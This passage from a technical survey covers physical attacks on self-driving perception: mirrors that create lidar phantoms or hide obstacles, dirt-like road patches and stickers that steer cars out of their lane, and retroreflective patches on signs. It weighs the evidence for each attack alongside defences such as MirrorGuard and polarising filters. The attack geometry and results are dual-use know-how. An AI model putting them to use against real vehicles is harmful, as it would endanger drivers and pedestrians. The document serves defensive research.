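A further test combined PointPillars, a lidar detector, with YOLOv5, a camera detector, in a system that reports a car if either detector does. In an 80-frame simulated approach to the sheet, YOLOv5 never reported a car, but PointPillars, and therefore the combined system, reported one in 33 frames. Adding BBValidator eliminated these false detections, and the system still found a real car in all 80 frames of a comparison run. At higher thresholds, PointPillars sometimes missed the real car, and only YOLOv5 found it.

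BBValidator counts the points in a box without checking whether they form a car, so it would miss any phantom that contains enough points. A false box that includes part of a kerb or a bush may pass. The check also fails against phantoms made of reflected objects, because these consist of points.

### What an occupancy grid would record

An occupancy grid without a learned detector would not report a car on the sheet, because no returns come from there. The road surface under the sheet would stay unknown, which *Occ3D* (2023), a benchmark for three-dimensional occupancy maps, calls "unobserved".

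Lidar beams would cross much of the space above the sheet on their way to the road beyond, showing that this space is empty. For example, a beam from a lidar 1.73 m high that lands 20 m away is about 87 cm above the ground at 10 m, where a real car would have blocked it. The point cloud therefore contains evidence against the phantom, but PointPillars does not use it. Hu and colleagues gave a detector this free-space information as an extra input, and *SSC-Priors* (2026) describes the gain in accuracy as substantial. Nobody appears to have tested such a detector against Shadow Hack.

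A simpler check is to look for points behind the reported car, as Woo, Hwang and colleagues (2020) did in *False Positive Removal for 3D Vehicle Detection with Penetrated Point Classifier* to remove ordinary false alarms. Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) predict that Shadow-Catcher, which also inspects the area behind a detected object, would miss the attack because the sheet leaves a gap in the points that resembles a shadow. They did not test this, and there is reason to doubt it, because the gap ends where the sheet ends, while the shadow of a real car 10 m away would continue for tens of metres.

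A robot that relies on a grid could still stop or steer around the sheet without detecting any object, because some planners refuse to enter unknown cells. This is sensible, since a gap in the road surface can also be a hole. An upright mirror beside the road is harder for a grid to handle. Its phantoms consist of real returns, so they fill the grid as well, as Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues (2026) explain in *MirrorGuard*, and the attacker doesn't need to know which detector the vehicle uses.

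## How does a roadside mirror create or hide an obstacle, and can the lidar notice?

If a mirror redirects a pulse, the lidar measures the pulse's travel time correctly but puts the point in the wrong place. In September 2025, Yahia and colleagues used flat mirrors to make a phantom car appear in front of a self-driving vehicle and to make a traffic cone disappear from the vehicle's point cloud.

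### Where the phantom appears

Suppose a pulse hits a mirror 8 m away, reflects off it and reaches a parked car 5 m from the mirror. Some of the light returns by the same route, so the lidar measures

d = d₁ + d₂ = 8 m + 5 m = 13 m

where d₁ is the distance from the lidar to the mirror and d₂ the distance from the mirror to the car. The lidar places the point 13 m away along the original direction. That is 5 m behind the mirror, where there may be only open road.

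The same happens to every point of the car that the lidar sees in the mirror. If q is the true position of such a point, m is any point on the mirror and n is a vector of length one perpendicular to the mirror, the lidar places the point at

q′ = q − 2((q − m)·n)n

The product (q − m)·n is the distance from the point to the mirror's plane, so the formula moves the point straight through the mirror to the same distance on the other side. The phantom has the same size and shape as the real car, but with left and right swapped.

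The formula does not include the lidar's position, so if the mirror and the parked car stand still, the phantom also stands still while the vehicle drives towards it. Successive scans add points in the same place, as they would for a real car. The vehicle's position determines only how much of the phantom is visible, because the mirror limits the lidar's view of it as a window would.

A mirror can also reflect the approaching vehicle, and then the phantom moves. The phantom is always as far behind the mirror as the vehicle is in front of it, so a vehicle driving straight at the mirror at 2 m/s closes on its phantom at 4 m/s.

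### How a mirror hides a real object

A clean mirror in front of a traffic cone can hide the cone from a lidar without itself appearing as an obstacle, because it scatters little light back. An opaque board would also hide the cone, but the lidar would detect the board.

The result depends on where the mirror sends the beams. Beams reflected into the sky produce no return. Beams reflected onto the road do, and this case is more deceptive. A lidar on the roof sends beams down to a mirror near the ground. An upright mirror doesn't change their downward slope, so they hit the road in front of it. The lidar calculates positions as if the beams had travelled straight through the mirror, so on a level road it places these points on the ground behind the mirror, where the cone stands.

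Software that separates the ground from obstacles then finds an unbroken road surface. A check for missing returns would find nothing wrong, because points from the false stretch of road have replaced the cone's points.

### Tests with a real lidar

Yahia and colleagues ran their experiments in a closed car park and on an adjacent road on their campus, in dry weather and daylight. Their lidar, an Ouster OS1-128 with 128 scan lines, sat on the roof of a car and recorded ten scans a second. The mirrors cost about 60 dollars in total.

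To hide an object, the researchers placed a mirror between the stationary car and a traffic cone half a metre tall. They tried four mirror orientations, with two runs of about 100 scans each. The cone produced a dense cluster of points without the mirror and none with it, in any orientation, so the effect does not depend on precise alignment. But the mirror covered the whole cone from the lidar's viewpoint, and the lidar on a moving car might detect the cone past the mirror's edge.

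To create a phantom, the team drove past a mirror at about 8 km/h, trying three mirror sizes at three angles. A phantom appeared in all nine combinations, and it looked more solid with a larger mirror. Bouferroum and colleagues later labelled 224 scans from these drives by hand, and their counts average about 43 phantom points per scan for the smallest mirror and 128 for the largest. The mirror's size had no noticeable effect on the phantom's position, as expected, because the formula depends only on the mirror's plane and not on its edges.

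The angle determined where and when the phantom appeared. At the shallowest angle, it appeared suddenly, close to the car and only briefly. At the steepest, it appeared earlier, further away and for longer, but with far fewer points. At the angle in between, it flickered from scan to scan.

As the car approached, the number of points rose to a peak and then fell. Few beams hit the mirror from far away, and once the car had come too close or gone past, the beams no longer reached the reflected object. An attacker can therefore create the phantom only along a limited stretch of road.

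### From the phantom to the brakes

The team then ran Autoware on the test vehicle, an electric Kia Soul. A driver first drove it manually while the software recorded its perception output. With the smallest mirror, the occupancy grid showed a thin line of occupied cells behind the mirror, and the object-detection network, CenterPoint, reported an unknown object. With the medium mirror, CenterPoint reported a car with 65% confidence. With the largest, the confidence was 74%, and the occupied area was about the size of a real car.

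These confidences were not typical of the whole approach. *Research Summary*, the project's web page, gives 74% as the maximum. Bouferroum and colleagues ran CenterPoint and PointPillars on 216 recorded scans that contained a phantom. CenterPoint reported a car in only 13 of them, and PointPillars in four.

A vehicle can still stop for a phantom that no detector recognises, because Autoware's planner stops for any obstacle in the vehicle's path, regardless of how its points are labelled. With the largest mirror, the phantom lay in the vehicle's path in 41 of 85 scans.

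In the next tests, Autoware drove the car at 8 km/h, with the largest mirror in place and a safety driver on board. The car stopped for the phantom at all three mirror angles. At the shallowest angle, the car had almost completed its turn when the phantom appeared a few metres away, and the car braked very abruptly. At the middle angle it stopped early in the turn, and at the steepest it stopped before the turn began.

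This is strong evidence that a mirror can stop a real vehicle, but not that it does so reliably. Yahia and colleagues describe what happened "in every successful attack" but don't give the number of drives. The 100% success rate on the project page is the share of mirror configurations that caused a perception failure, not the share of drives that ended in braking.

Autoware marked the hidden cone's position as free on its map, but the team did not let the car drive itself towards the cone. The evidence for hidden objects therefore covers the map but not the car's driving.

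No real vehicle crashed either. The study's collisions happened in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, where a car braked from over 25 km/h to a standstill in about a second and the car behind ran into it. This happened with all three mirror configurations the team tried. CARLA does not simulate mirrors, so the team's software added a cloud of points where a formula fitted to the outdoor tests predicted a phantom. CARLA's own driving program controlled the car instead of Autoware. The simulation therefore shows how sudden braking can lead to a crash once a phantom exists, but it adds no evidence that a mirror would produce one.

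### Why checks for injected pulses find nothing

A mirror returns the lidar's own light, so pulse fingerprinting accepts the reflection. Other defences look for inconsistencies in the point cloud instead. An attacker with a laser usually adds only a few points, and these rarely behave like a solid object. For example, the lidar may still detect the wall behind a fake car that should hide it.

A mirror phantom rarely has this flaw, because the lidar records a complete reflected scene, though in the wrong place. Near objects in the scene block the view of distant ones, and everything moves smoothly as the vehicle drives on.

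Bouferroum and colleagues tested three such checks on 191 phantoms from the recordings:

| Check | What it looks for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CARLO | beams that pass through a supposedly solid object | flagged no phantoms |
| ADoPT | points that do not move consistently between scans | flagged no phantoms |
| Shadow-Catcher | a missing or implausible lidar shadow | flagged 68% of phantoms, but 100% of comparable real cars in simulation |

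The team used a tight box around each phantom. With a box the size of a full car, CARLO flagged two phantoms. The team also rebuilt the checks from their published descriptions and gave ADoPT idealised motion data, so the results test the ideas rather than the original programs. The results are still consistent with the geometry.

Brightness is a better clue. The recorded phantoms were unusually dark, although Yahia and colleagues had suggested that a mirror could be detected by returns that were "too perfect", and one of the simple tests they considered flagged unusually bright points. A randomly chosen phantom point is brighter than another randomly chosen point only 13% of the time. A score that compares each point's darkness with its surroundings ranks the phantom point higher 87.5% of the time. This is still too weak to use alone, because shadows and fresh asphalt are also dark.

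### How MirrorGuard recognises a reflection

MirrorGuard, which Bouferroum and colleagues published in November 2026, filters the point cloud before any other software uses it. Three of its five authors also worked on the original attack. The filter uses only the vehicle's position and the lidar's distances, directions and brightness values. It relies on three consequences of a reflection.

A phantom must lie behind a surface of limited size. If the lidar is at the origin and p is the phantom point, the line of sight to p crosses the plane of the mirror at λp, where

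λ = (m·n) / (p·n)

The mirror stands between the lidar and the phantom only if λ is between 0 and 1. In the example above, λ is 8/13, or about 0.62. The crossing point λp must also lie within the mirror's outline. The team checked this by hand on one recording, and all 1,343 reflected points met the condition.

The surface is also opaque, so a beam that hits it cannot reach anything behind it. A point that appears behind the surface on the same line of sight therefore cannot be a direct return.

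The lidar's light reflects off the mirror twice, once on the way out and once on the way back. If the mirror reflects a fraction ρ of the light each time, the return has ρ² of the strength it would have with a perfect mirror. For a reflectance of 0.9, that is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

The recorded phantoms were much darker than this loss can explain, with only 14% to 17% of the brightness of other surfaces at the same distance. Most of the difference probably comes from the reflected vehicle, since car bodies can be dark in infrared light whatever their visible colour. The phantom of a white car had a relative brightness of 13.5%. A phantom is always dimmer than the object it copies, but it could still be brighter than its surroundings.

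The filter combines these clues as follows:

1. It removes the road surface and groups the remaining points into clusters.
2. It marks flat, upright clusters as possible mirrors.
3. It looks for more distant clusters that lie mostly in the directions covered by one of these surfaces.
4. It confirms such a cluster as a phantom if most of its points lie behind an unusually bright flat surface and the cluster is dark and persistent enough, which normally takes four scans.
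5. It deletes the phantom's points and similar dark points next to them, and continues to follow the phantom through scans in which a test briefly fails.

In the recordings, the mirrors and their mounting were 4 to 13 times as bright as their surroundings, so looking for a bright surface could reveal them even though a clean mirror returns little light. The mirror tiles were fixed to a white board, which may account for part of the brightness.

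A vehicle cannot do without its lidar for half a second while waiting for several scans, so MirrorGuard holds back only the points around suspected mirrors, on average 4.9% of a scan, and passes on the rest immediately. The held points reach the driving software 0.73 seconds after the scan. If a real pedestrian stood in the direction of a suspected mirror, a vehicle travelling at 20 km/h would cover another 4.1 m before the software received the pedestrian's points.

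### Results on the recordings

On the nine recorded drives, MirrorGuard removed 96.31% of the phantom's points. Its precision was 98.30%, the share of deleted points that were part of a reflection. It kept 99.99% of all other points, a figure that is high partly because most of a scan is nowhere near a mirror. Even behind the suspected mirrors, where errors are most likely, it wrongly deleted only 48 of 33,906 points.

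The points that remained after filtering produced a phantom on the vehicle's course in only one of the 85 scans, down from 41. CenterPoint still found 3,275 of the 3,296 real objects it had found before filtering.

On a server processor without a graphics card, the filter took 59 ms per scan on average and finished 98.9% of scans within the 100 ms before the next one arrived.

All nine recordings come from one site with one lidar, so they provide little evidence about other streets. The team fixed most of the filter's settings before using the recordings and did not adjust them for individual drives, but they based the limits of one extra alarm, for small clusters, on this attack's characteristics. When they switched off that alarm and another for sparse mirrors, the share of phantom points removed fell to 94.1%, so the tuning cannot explain much of the result.

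A comparison with machine learning suggests that the physical approach transfers better to new mirror angles. The team trained five existing models on the labelled recordings. LMNet had the highest recall, finding 98.4% of phantom points, slightly more than MirrorGuard. When the team withheld one mirror angle from training and tested on it, LMNet found only 50.0% on average, while MirrorGuard, which needs no training, removed 96.6%.

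The team also ran it on two public recordings of ordinary city driving. It deleted no points on the road ahead and at most 0.0134% of the points elsewhere, all from dark real objects.

### Driving with the filter switched on

MirrorGuard's complete drives were simulated in CARLA, with Autoware in control. It has not yet controlled the input of a real moving vehicle. To simulate the mirror more realistically than in the earlier study, Bouferroum and colleagues placed a second virtual lidar at the mirror image of the first and kept only the returns whose lines of sight crossed the mirror. When they compared the simulation with a real mirror indoors, the measured points around the phantom were typically 6 cm from the nearest simulated ones.

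They tested two mirror angles with ten drives each, and at one of the angles they made further drives with a second car following:

| Drive | Stops | Rear-end crashes |
|---|---|---|
| No attack, MirrorGuard on | 0 of 20 | 0 of 5 |
| Mirror present, reflection switched off | 0 of 20 | 0 of 4 |
| Attack, no defence | 20 of 20 | 5 of 5 |
| Attack, MirrorGuard on | 0 of 20 | 0 of 5 |

The drives with the reflection switched off show that the vehicle stopped for the phantom, not the board. The stops were short, with a median of 0.88 seconds at the angle used for the crash tests. As the vehicle approached, less of the phantom was visible, and CenterPoint no longer recognised it as a car. Autoware then drove on, although each scan still contained over a hundred phantom points. Even so, the stop was long enough for the following car, whose simulated driver needed 1.75 seconds to react, to hit the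 vehicle.

Speed limits MirrorGuard because the lidar completes fewer scans as a faster vehicle passes the mirror. In simulation, MirrorGuard removed the phantom on every drive up to 30 km/h. At 35 km/h, it missed the phantom on one of five drives at each of two angles. The phantom was visible in only three scans on those drives, and Autoware itself hardly registered it.

### An attacker who knows the filter

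A defence is of little use if it works only while it is secret, so Bouferroum and colleagues also considered an attacker who knows the whole design and every setting.

The darkness test is the obvious target for an attacker. When the team doubled the phantom's brightness, MirrorGuard removed 89.3% of the phantom's points on the real recordings and 81.6% in simulation, and the vehicle still did not stop in ten complete simulated drives. For even brighter phantoms, the team suggests switching off the darkness test. The filter then removed 89.2% of the points on the recordings, even when they were 100 times brighter, and 79.6% in simulation. An operator therefore has to choose between a filter that performs better against ordinary phantoms and one that is less affected by bright ones.

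An attacker could also try to make the filter remove a real object by placing a phantom next to it. In simulation, the filter removed at most 7.2% of a pedestrian's points and 1.2% of a car's, too few to make either disappear.

MirrorGuard must also find the mirror, and a better-hidden mirror would return less light. The team simulated such a mirror by deleting three quarters of the mirror's points from the recordings, and the filter still removed 89% of the phantom. They did not test a mirror that returns almost no light. The cone experiment suggests that this case is realistic, because its occupancy grid contained neither the cone nor the mirror.

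These results are encouraging, but the team chose the attacks, simulated them by changing data, and limited the attacker to a single flat, motionless mirror. The filter is only guaranteed to work if the mirror is large enough to look flat and bright enough to stand out, and if the phantom is not too far behind the mirror and stays in view for several scans. An attacker who knows these conditions would try to avoid meeting them, and nobody has yet reported trying this with real mirrors.

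### What the filter leaves open

MirrorGuard does nothing about hidden objects. It removes the road surface before phantom detection, so a false stretch of road behind a mirror never becomes a candidate. Even if it did, deleting those points would not reveal the hidden cone. The best a lidar filter could do is mark the area behind the mirror as unknown, so that the vehicle approaches carefully.

MirrorGuard does not cover curved mirrors, which distort the image, or light that bounces off two mirrors, which takes a path that the single-reflection formula does not describe. It does not cover moving mirrors either. They break the assumption that the surface stays in place between scans, and can also confuse a robot about its own position.

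Both teams tested the real mirrors only in good weather. Rain or dirt on a mirror scatters light, which could weaken the phantom but could also change the brightness values the filter relies on. A thermal camera could provide a separate check but requires extra hardware.

Ordinary windows are a harder problem because they are not opaque. A lidar can detect both a real person through a shop window and the reflection of another person in the same pane, so MirrorGuard's assumption that everything behind the surface is false does not hold. MirrorGuard has not yet been tested specifically on glass façades or wet roads.

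### Other ways to remove reflections

Researchers studying glass often use information that an ordinary point cloud lacks. A full-waveform lidar records how the strength of the returning light changes over time, instead of reducing it to one or a few distances. In *Ghost-FWL*, Ikeda, Hara and colleagues (2026) recorded such data at ten indoor and outdoor sites and trained a neural network to classify each peak in the signal as glass, a real object, a reflection or noise. The network removed 91.8% of the false points at three sites not used in training. On a separate set of 102 frames, a detector mistook 67.9% of the reflections for pedestrians when it used the three strongest peaks, and 1.34% after filtering.

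The method suits windows better than MirrorGuard does, because it does not have to reject everything behind the glass. But the team had to tap the lidar's internal electronics, since commercial models do not normally output the full signal. Their software processed only about two complete frames a second, which is too slow for driving. The method recognised some reflections from water and metal, but the team did not measure how well it works on those surfaces or test it against a deliberately placed mirror.

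Ikeda and colleagues argue that methods based only on geometry cannot work on a moving lidar, because the reflected object is often outside its field of view. Their argument applies to methods that search for the real object that produced each reflection. MirrorGuard avoids the problem because it needs only the mirror in view.

Surveyors can search their scans for the real object that produced a reflection, because their scanners stand still and record the whole surroundings in great detail. Some methods compare scans from several positions, since a real wall is visible from many places but a reflection is visible only where the glass lies in the line of sight. A car that passes a mirror in a few seconds doesn't have time for these methods.

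*GRAR* (Shao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes software that removes false points caused by reflections in glass, using only one survey scan. The glass is often missing from the point cloud, so the software locates it with the help of photographs from a camera on the scanner. It then reflects each suspicious point back across the glass and checks whether a real object of similar shape stands there. Its F1 score, which combines the share of false points found with the share of deletions that were correct, averaged 0.891 over six scenes. The method assumes flat glass and was less reliable on trees, whose reflections often show only part of the foliage.

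## How do floor markings and reflective patches mislead a camera?

A false lane line can steer a vehicle into danger even if the vehicle detects every real obstacle, judges its distance correctly and reports no phantom obstacles. The vehicle misjudges where the road goes and follows a false path.

### From painted lines to a path

Lane centring is a driver-assistance feature that keeps a car in the middle of its lane while the driver supervises. Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Dirty Road Can Attack*, describe how a typical system works:

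1. It crops the camera image to the stretch of road ahead.
2. A neural network marks points that probably belong to lane lines, and the software fits a smooth curve through them.
3. The controller calculates a path, usually midway between the left and right curves.
4. It chooses steering angles that follow this path, within a limit on how fast the steering may turn.

If y_L(x) and y_R(x) are the sideways positions of the two lines at a distance x ahead, the path is

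y(x) = (y_L(x) + y_R(x)) / 2

A one-metre error in one line therefore moves the path by half a metre, and the same error in both lines moves it by one metre.

Sato and colleagues calculate that, because of the steering limit, a single false image moves a car travelling at 72 km/h sideways by at most 0.3 mm before the next image arrives. To have a noticeable effect, a marking has to mislead the camera many times in a row, while each steering correction changes what the camera sees next.

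A false path doesn't have to curve sharply to take a car out of its lane. A car that follows a bend of radius R at speed v moves sideways by roughly v²t²/(2R) in time t. At 72 km/h and a radius of 220 m, an ordinary bend on a country road, it moves about 0.74 m in 0.9 seconds. Sato and colleagues give 0.735 m as the sideways distance needed to leave a motorway lane.

Safety features that detect obstacles are of limited use against these attacks. Automatic emergency braking cannot react until the car has turned towards an obstacle. An occupancy grid may correctly show the oncoming lane as free because no car is in it yet.

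### Stickers in front of a Tesla

The best-known test on a real car dates from March 2019, when Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* described two attempts to mislead a Tesla with markings on the road.

The researchers first tried to make the car overlook a real lane line. Patches around the line made it disappear from the car's display, but even the smallest patches that worked were so conspicuous that a driver would probably notice them. The team suspected that Tesla had trained its network on many broken and partly covered lines, and that this made it good at recognising a line from little evidence.

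They then exploited this strength by putting a few small stickers on the ground at an intersection, where the real lines stop. The car treated the stickers as a continuation of its lane and drove into the oncoming lane. The team doesn't report the number of drives, so the test shows that this could happen but not how often.

Tencent Keen Security Lab published its results with a reply from Tesla, which said this was "not a real-world concern" because a driver can override Autopilot at any time and should be ready to do so. Tesla added that it had never seen a customer affected by any of the research in the report.

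Members of the same lab later repeated the test on a Model S with the same software version. In *Too Good to Be Safe*, Jing, Tang and colleagues used a computer search to find markings that were faint to a person but produced a strong lane in the car's output. As the car drove through a crossroads at about 40 km/h, it moved 5.1 m sideways and continued in the oncoming lane. Tesla confirmed that the markings could change the car's behaviour, again stressed that drivers must pay attention, and mentioned no plan for a fix.

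Jing and colleagues argue that a driver could not react in time, because the swerve took only 0.918 seconds and people take at least 1.2 seconds to react to unexpected events. The 0.918-second figure is hard to believe, because moving 5.1 m sideways in that time from a straight course would require a sideways acceleration of about 12 m/s², more than ordinary tyres can provide. The swerve must have taken longer, so an attentive driver would have more time to react, though perhaps not enough if another car is coming.

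One suggested defense is for the software to reject lines that are unusually small or bend too sharply, and to consider oncoming traffic and satellite positioning before it follows a line.

### A patch that looks like dirt

Sato and colleagues objected that the Tencent test took place in an area without lane lines, where lane centring is not meant to work. They wanted to know whether an attacker could redirect a car on a properly marked road. They targeted OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that owners can add to many ordinary cars.

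One attack uses a printed road patch with grey stains, which looks to a person like a dirty road repair and leaves the real lane lines visible. The stains are optimised, with full knowledge of OpenPilot's network, to make the detected lane lines bend to one side. An attempt counted as a success if the car left its lane within 2.5 seconds, a common estimate of a driver's reaction time.

No single test covered the whole chain from a printed patch to a crash:

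| Test | What was real | What was simulated or missing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 scenarios from 40 recorded drives | camera images of the road | patch, car's movement | car left its lane in 97.5% to 100% of scenarios, after 0.9 seconds on average |
| paper road at 1:12 scale | printed patch, camera, lane detection | moving car | steering command of 24.5° to the left instead of 0.9° to the right |
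| driving simulator | OpenPilot software | road, patch, car | collision in every run, from 18 starting positions on each of two roads |
| Toyota Camry at 45 km/h | car, brakes, warning systems | patch (the team fed its effect into the software) | car hit cardboard boxes beside the lane in 10 of 10 runs |

Together, the tests are strong evidence that the attack was feasible against this software, but the 10 collisions do not measure how reliably a full-size patch on a real road would produce the false lines.

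In the Camry runs, the lane departure warning stayed silent because it used the same false lines as the steering. The forward collision warning sounded in five runs, on average 0.46 seconds before impact, and the emergency brakes never engaged. Sato and colleagues suspect that Toyota sets the brakes to act only when a crash is almost certain. The obstacle was also cardboard, which reflects radar weakly, so the brakes might have responded better to a real car.

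Real lane lines offer some protection against cruder methods. When the team replaced the optimised stains with a plain white line over the same area, the attack succeeded in between 2.5% and 53.75% of scenarios, depending on the size of the area, whereas the stains succeeded in 66% to 100%. A patch optimised for one of three OpenPilot networks worked on another in 63% of cases on average.

In a survey of 100 people, fewer than 15% said they would take over from the system if they saw the less visible versions of the patch 2.5 seconds before it took effect. The team also tried five ways of filtering the camera image, including compression and blurring, but the attack still succeeded at least 99% of the time whenever the filter was mild enough to leave normal driving intact. They considered checking against a stored lane map more promising, but errors in the car's estimated position could cause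 false alarms.

### Newer lane-keeping systems

These results concern software from 2018 and 2019. Newer versions of OpenPilot use a network that predicts the car's course directly from the images. In *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) tested version 0.9.7 in a simulator. They altered the predicted curvature of the road by amounts taken from earlier studies, without showing the software a patch. Their work therefore examines what happens after a successful deception and leaves open whether the newer network is easier or harder to deceive.

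They found sideways deviations difficult to stop. Simulated drivers prevented notably more accidents when they were very alert. Emergency braking could also help, even though it is meant to prevent collisions with vehicles ahead. The team stresses that it needs its own sensor.

Some research systems have no separate lane detection. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested simulated printed patches on four such planners with one recorded drive. The patches lowered the driving score enough to count as a successful attack on all four. They mainly caused frontal collisions, and the cars never left the road or entered the wrong lane. But the patches had been optimised for collisions, so this is weak evidence that a marking could not redirect these planners. A random pattern also had a 100% success rate on one planner without causing more collisions, so a success rate is hard to interpret without its definition.

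Another recent design builds a small map of lane boundaries and road edges as the vehicle drives. According to *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (2025), earlier physical attacks had focused on lane detection, and nobody had tested them on this kind of map-building.

Ordinary roads can mislead newer systems without any attacker. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions*, simulated 14 kinds of misleading patterns, such as shadows, reflections and tyre marks. The patterns reduced lane detectors' accuracy by 5.27% on average, and shadows reduced it most, by 7.20%. These averages are modest, but some of the errors led to accidents in simulated drives with OpenPilot. The team also describes dangerous failures in real traffic scenes. All the documented cases of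 real cars swerving because of deliberate markings come from researchers' own tests.

### Vehicles that follow tape

Some factory carts follow a strip of tape or paint on the floor. A camera or simple optical sensor measures how far the strip lies to the left or right of the cart's centre, and the controller steers to reduce that distance. Other carts follow magnetic tape or a buried wire, which a purely visual marking cannot imitate.

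An optical cart is designed to follow the marking on the floor. If somebody lays an extra strip and the cart follows it, the sensor has detected the strip correctly, so a better detector would not help. The cart needs separate information about its route. For example, it could measure the distance it has travelled and stop if the tape bends where the stored route is straight.

A safety scanner would still stop the cart in front of a person or a rack, but it would not detect a wrong turn through free space. The road experiments provide little evidence of how often a cart could be misdirected this way in practice, because they tested neural networks that pick out lane lines among cracks and stains, not tape-following carts.

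### Signs that change under headlights

A camera can also misread a marking that looks normal to people nearby. In *Trapped by Their Own Light*, Tsuruoka, Sato and colleagues (2025) stuck retroreflective patches on traffic signs, matching the colour of the surface underneath. A patch blends in by day, but at night it reflects the headlights back towards the car, and the camera sees a bright shape across the sign. Retroreflection is also the property that overloads a lidar.

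The attack targets traffic signs. It can make a car miss a stop sign or misread a speed limit, but it doesn't hide obstacles or make the car see false ones.

The team first drove a camera towards a stop sign and a 65 mph sign at 5, 15 and 25 km/h, with five runs per condition. They used both a detector that finds and identifies signs in one step and a classifier that receives an image already cropped to the sign. A frame counted as a success if the recognition system missed or misread the sign.

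The attack on the speed sign succeeded in at least 96% of frames at every speed and distance. For the stop sign, the success rate beyond 35 m was at least 93.4% at 5 km/h. The study reports this result for all speeds, but its table shows 87% and 89% for the classifier at 25 km/h in the two farthest distance ranges. Closer to the stop sign, the success rate varied between 28% and 100%. A car that recognises the sign only at this closer range may have to brake hard.

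The attack on the stop sign also depended more on darkness than the attack on the speed sign did. In a stationary test near sunset, its success rate rose from 41.5% to 85.9% as the light fell from 1,170 to 900 lux, roughly the level 20 minutes before sunset. The attack on the speed sign worked in more than 90% of images at 4,000 lux.

The patches' success depended heavily on the detector's training data. In simulation, they deceived one detector about the stop sign in 90% to 100% of attempts, but in at most 5% when the same type of detector was trained on a different collection of signs. The high figures from the drives therefore apply only to the models tested, and a manufacturer's system could do much better or worse.

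Two production cars resisted the patch somewhat better. The team drove a 2024 Toyota Yaris and a 2024 Nissan e-Note past a Japanese 30 km/h sign 20 times each, at 5 km/h. With the patch, the Yaris recognised the sign in 40% of runs, down from 95%, and the e-Note in 25%, down from 90%. The reported attack success rates of 60% and 75% therefore include a few failures that would have happened without the patch. Tsuruoka and colleagues think the cars resist better because they combine detections over a short time. The team recorded what the cars displayed, not whether they changed speed.

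### Would anyone notice?

Fifty people rated pictures of signs from 1 (very natural) to 5 (very unnatural), and the team kept the ratings from the 37 who passed an attention check. Unmodified signs averaged 1.81, the two versions of the retroreflective patch averaged 1.94 and 2.04, and two older sticker attacks averaged 3.69 and 4.19.

The patch was less convincing from the driver's position at night, 20 m away, where one version scored 2.82, while one of the older attacks was almost invisible and scored 1.94. The participants looked at still pictures on a computer and judged only whether the sign looked natural. A driver who finds a sign slightly odd can still read it and, if paying attention, can correct the car.

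### Crossed polarising filters

The defence that Tsuruoka and colleagues propose, DPR Shield, uses two polarising filters, which let through light that vibrates in one direction. One covers the headlight and the other the camera, turned by 90 degrees. If light keeps its polarisation, the share that passes the second filter is

I / I₀ = cos²θ

where θ is the angle between the filters. At 90 degrees this is zero. Light from a retroreflective patch largely keeps its polarisation, so the camera's filter blocks most of it. A rough surface scrambles the polarisation, and about half of its light still gets through.

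The team tested the filters with a stationary camera 15 m from the signs. Without the filters, the patches succeeded every time. With the filters on, the detector and the classifier again recognised the stop sign in 100% of images. For the speed sign, the detector reached 100% and the classifier 75%. Recognition of unmodified signs stayed at 100%.

These are good results for a method that needs no computing power, but they cover only one distance. The explanation also assumes that the sign itself scatters light diffusely, whereas real road signs are usually retroreflective so that drivers can read them at night. The filters could therefore darken the whole sign, which would matter most at long distances, where little light returns. Even an ideal filter on the headlight absorbs half of its unpolarised light, leaving the driver less light to see by.

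Patches made with glass beads looked dark through the filters. This did no harm on a red stop sign, but on a white background the dark area itself reduced accuracy. Tsuruoka and colleagues did not test patches designed to get past the filters, but they suggest that a mixture of reflective materials might do so.

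## When does a camera take a picture for a real scene?

A single camera image does not record distance, so software can identify every line and sign in it correctly and still get the distance wrong. A flat picture produces the same image as the scene it depicts if it sends the same light to the camera from the same directions. Software that relies on a single camera therefore has to infer whether the car is facing a picture or a real scene from what roads usually look like.

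### One image, many scenes

The simplest model of a camera treats the lens as a single point through which all the light passes. A spot at a sideways position X, a height Y and a distance Z then appears in the image at

x = fX / Z and y = fY / Z

where f is the focal length, a constant of the camera. Doubling X, Y and Z leaves x and y unchanged. A car 1.5 m tall at a distance of 10 m looks the same as a perfect 1:24 model of it, about 6 cm tall, at 42 cm. A sharper camera would not help, because both scenes would produce the same sharp image.

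Monocular depth estimation is the usual way round this problem. A neural network estimates a distance for every pixel from cues that it learned in training. Cars have a typical size, lane lines converge towards the horizon, and the grain of asphalt looks finer further away. Height in the image is another cue. If the camera is at height h above a level road, a point on the road that appears y below the horizon is at the distance

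Z = fh / y

With a camera 1.4 m above the road and a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a patch of road 70 pixels below the horizon is 20 m away, and one 14 pixels below it is 100 m away. Training on level roads rewards estimates that agree with this geometry, even if the network doesn't calculate distance this way.

The formula is correct only for points on the road. Suppose a wall 20 m ahead carries a picture of the road continuing. The formula gives a distance of 100 m for a painted patch of asphalt 14 pixels below the horizon, although the patch is 20 m away. The wall's edges could reveal the error, but they are faint if the colours match on both sides.

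### What motion adds

A moving camera provides more information, because near things grow faster in the image than distant ones. If a car drives s metres straight ahead between two frames, the image of a stationary surface at distance Z grows by the factor

Z / (Z − s)

At 40 mph (64 km/h), a car covers 1.8 m in a tenth of a second. In that time, a wall 36 m away grows by 5.3% in the camera's image, while a real stretch of road 100 m away grows by 1.8% and a real hill 1 km away by 0.2%. If the road and hill are painted on the wall, both grow by 5.3%, which would never happen in a real landscape. Software can also calculate the time left until a collision without knowing the distance or speed, by dividing an object's size in the image by the rate at which that size grows.

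The movement is smallest straight ahead, where it matters most. A detail 20 pixels from the point the car is driving towards moves outwards by about 1 pixel in that tenth of a second if it is on the wall, and by about 0.4 pixels if it is on a real road 100 m away. The software has to distinguish the two while the car vibrates. Comparing frames further apart in time makes this easier but takes longer.

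A plain area such as a painted sky has no detail to track. Other vehicles are also a problem, because a car ahead moving at the same speed as the camera stays the same size from one image to the next, just like a mountain on the horizon. A stereo camera avoids the problem with vehicles by taking both images at once, although repeating patterns can make it match the wrong points.

### A wall painted like the road

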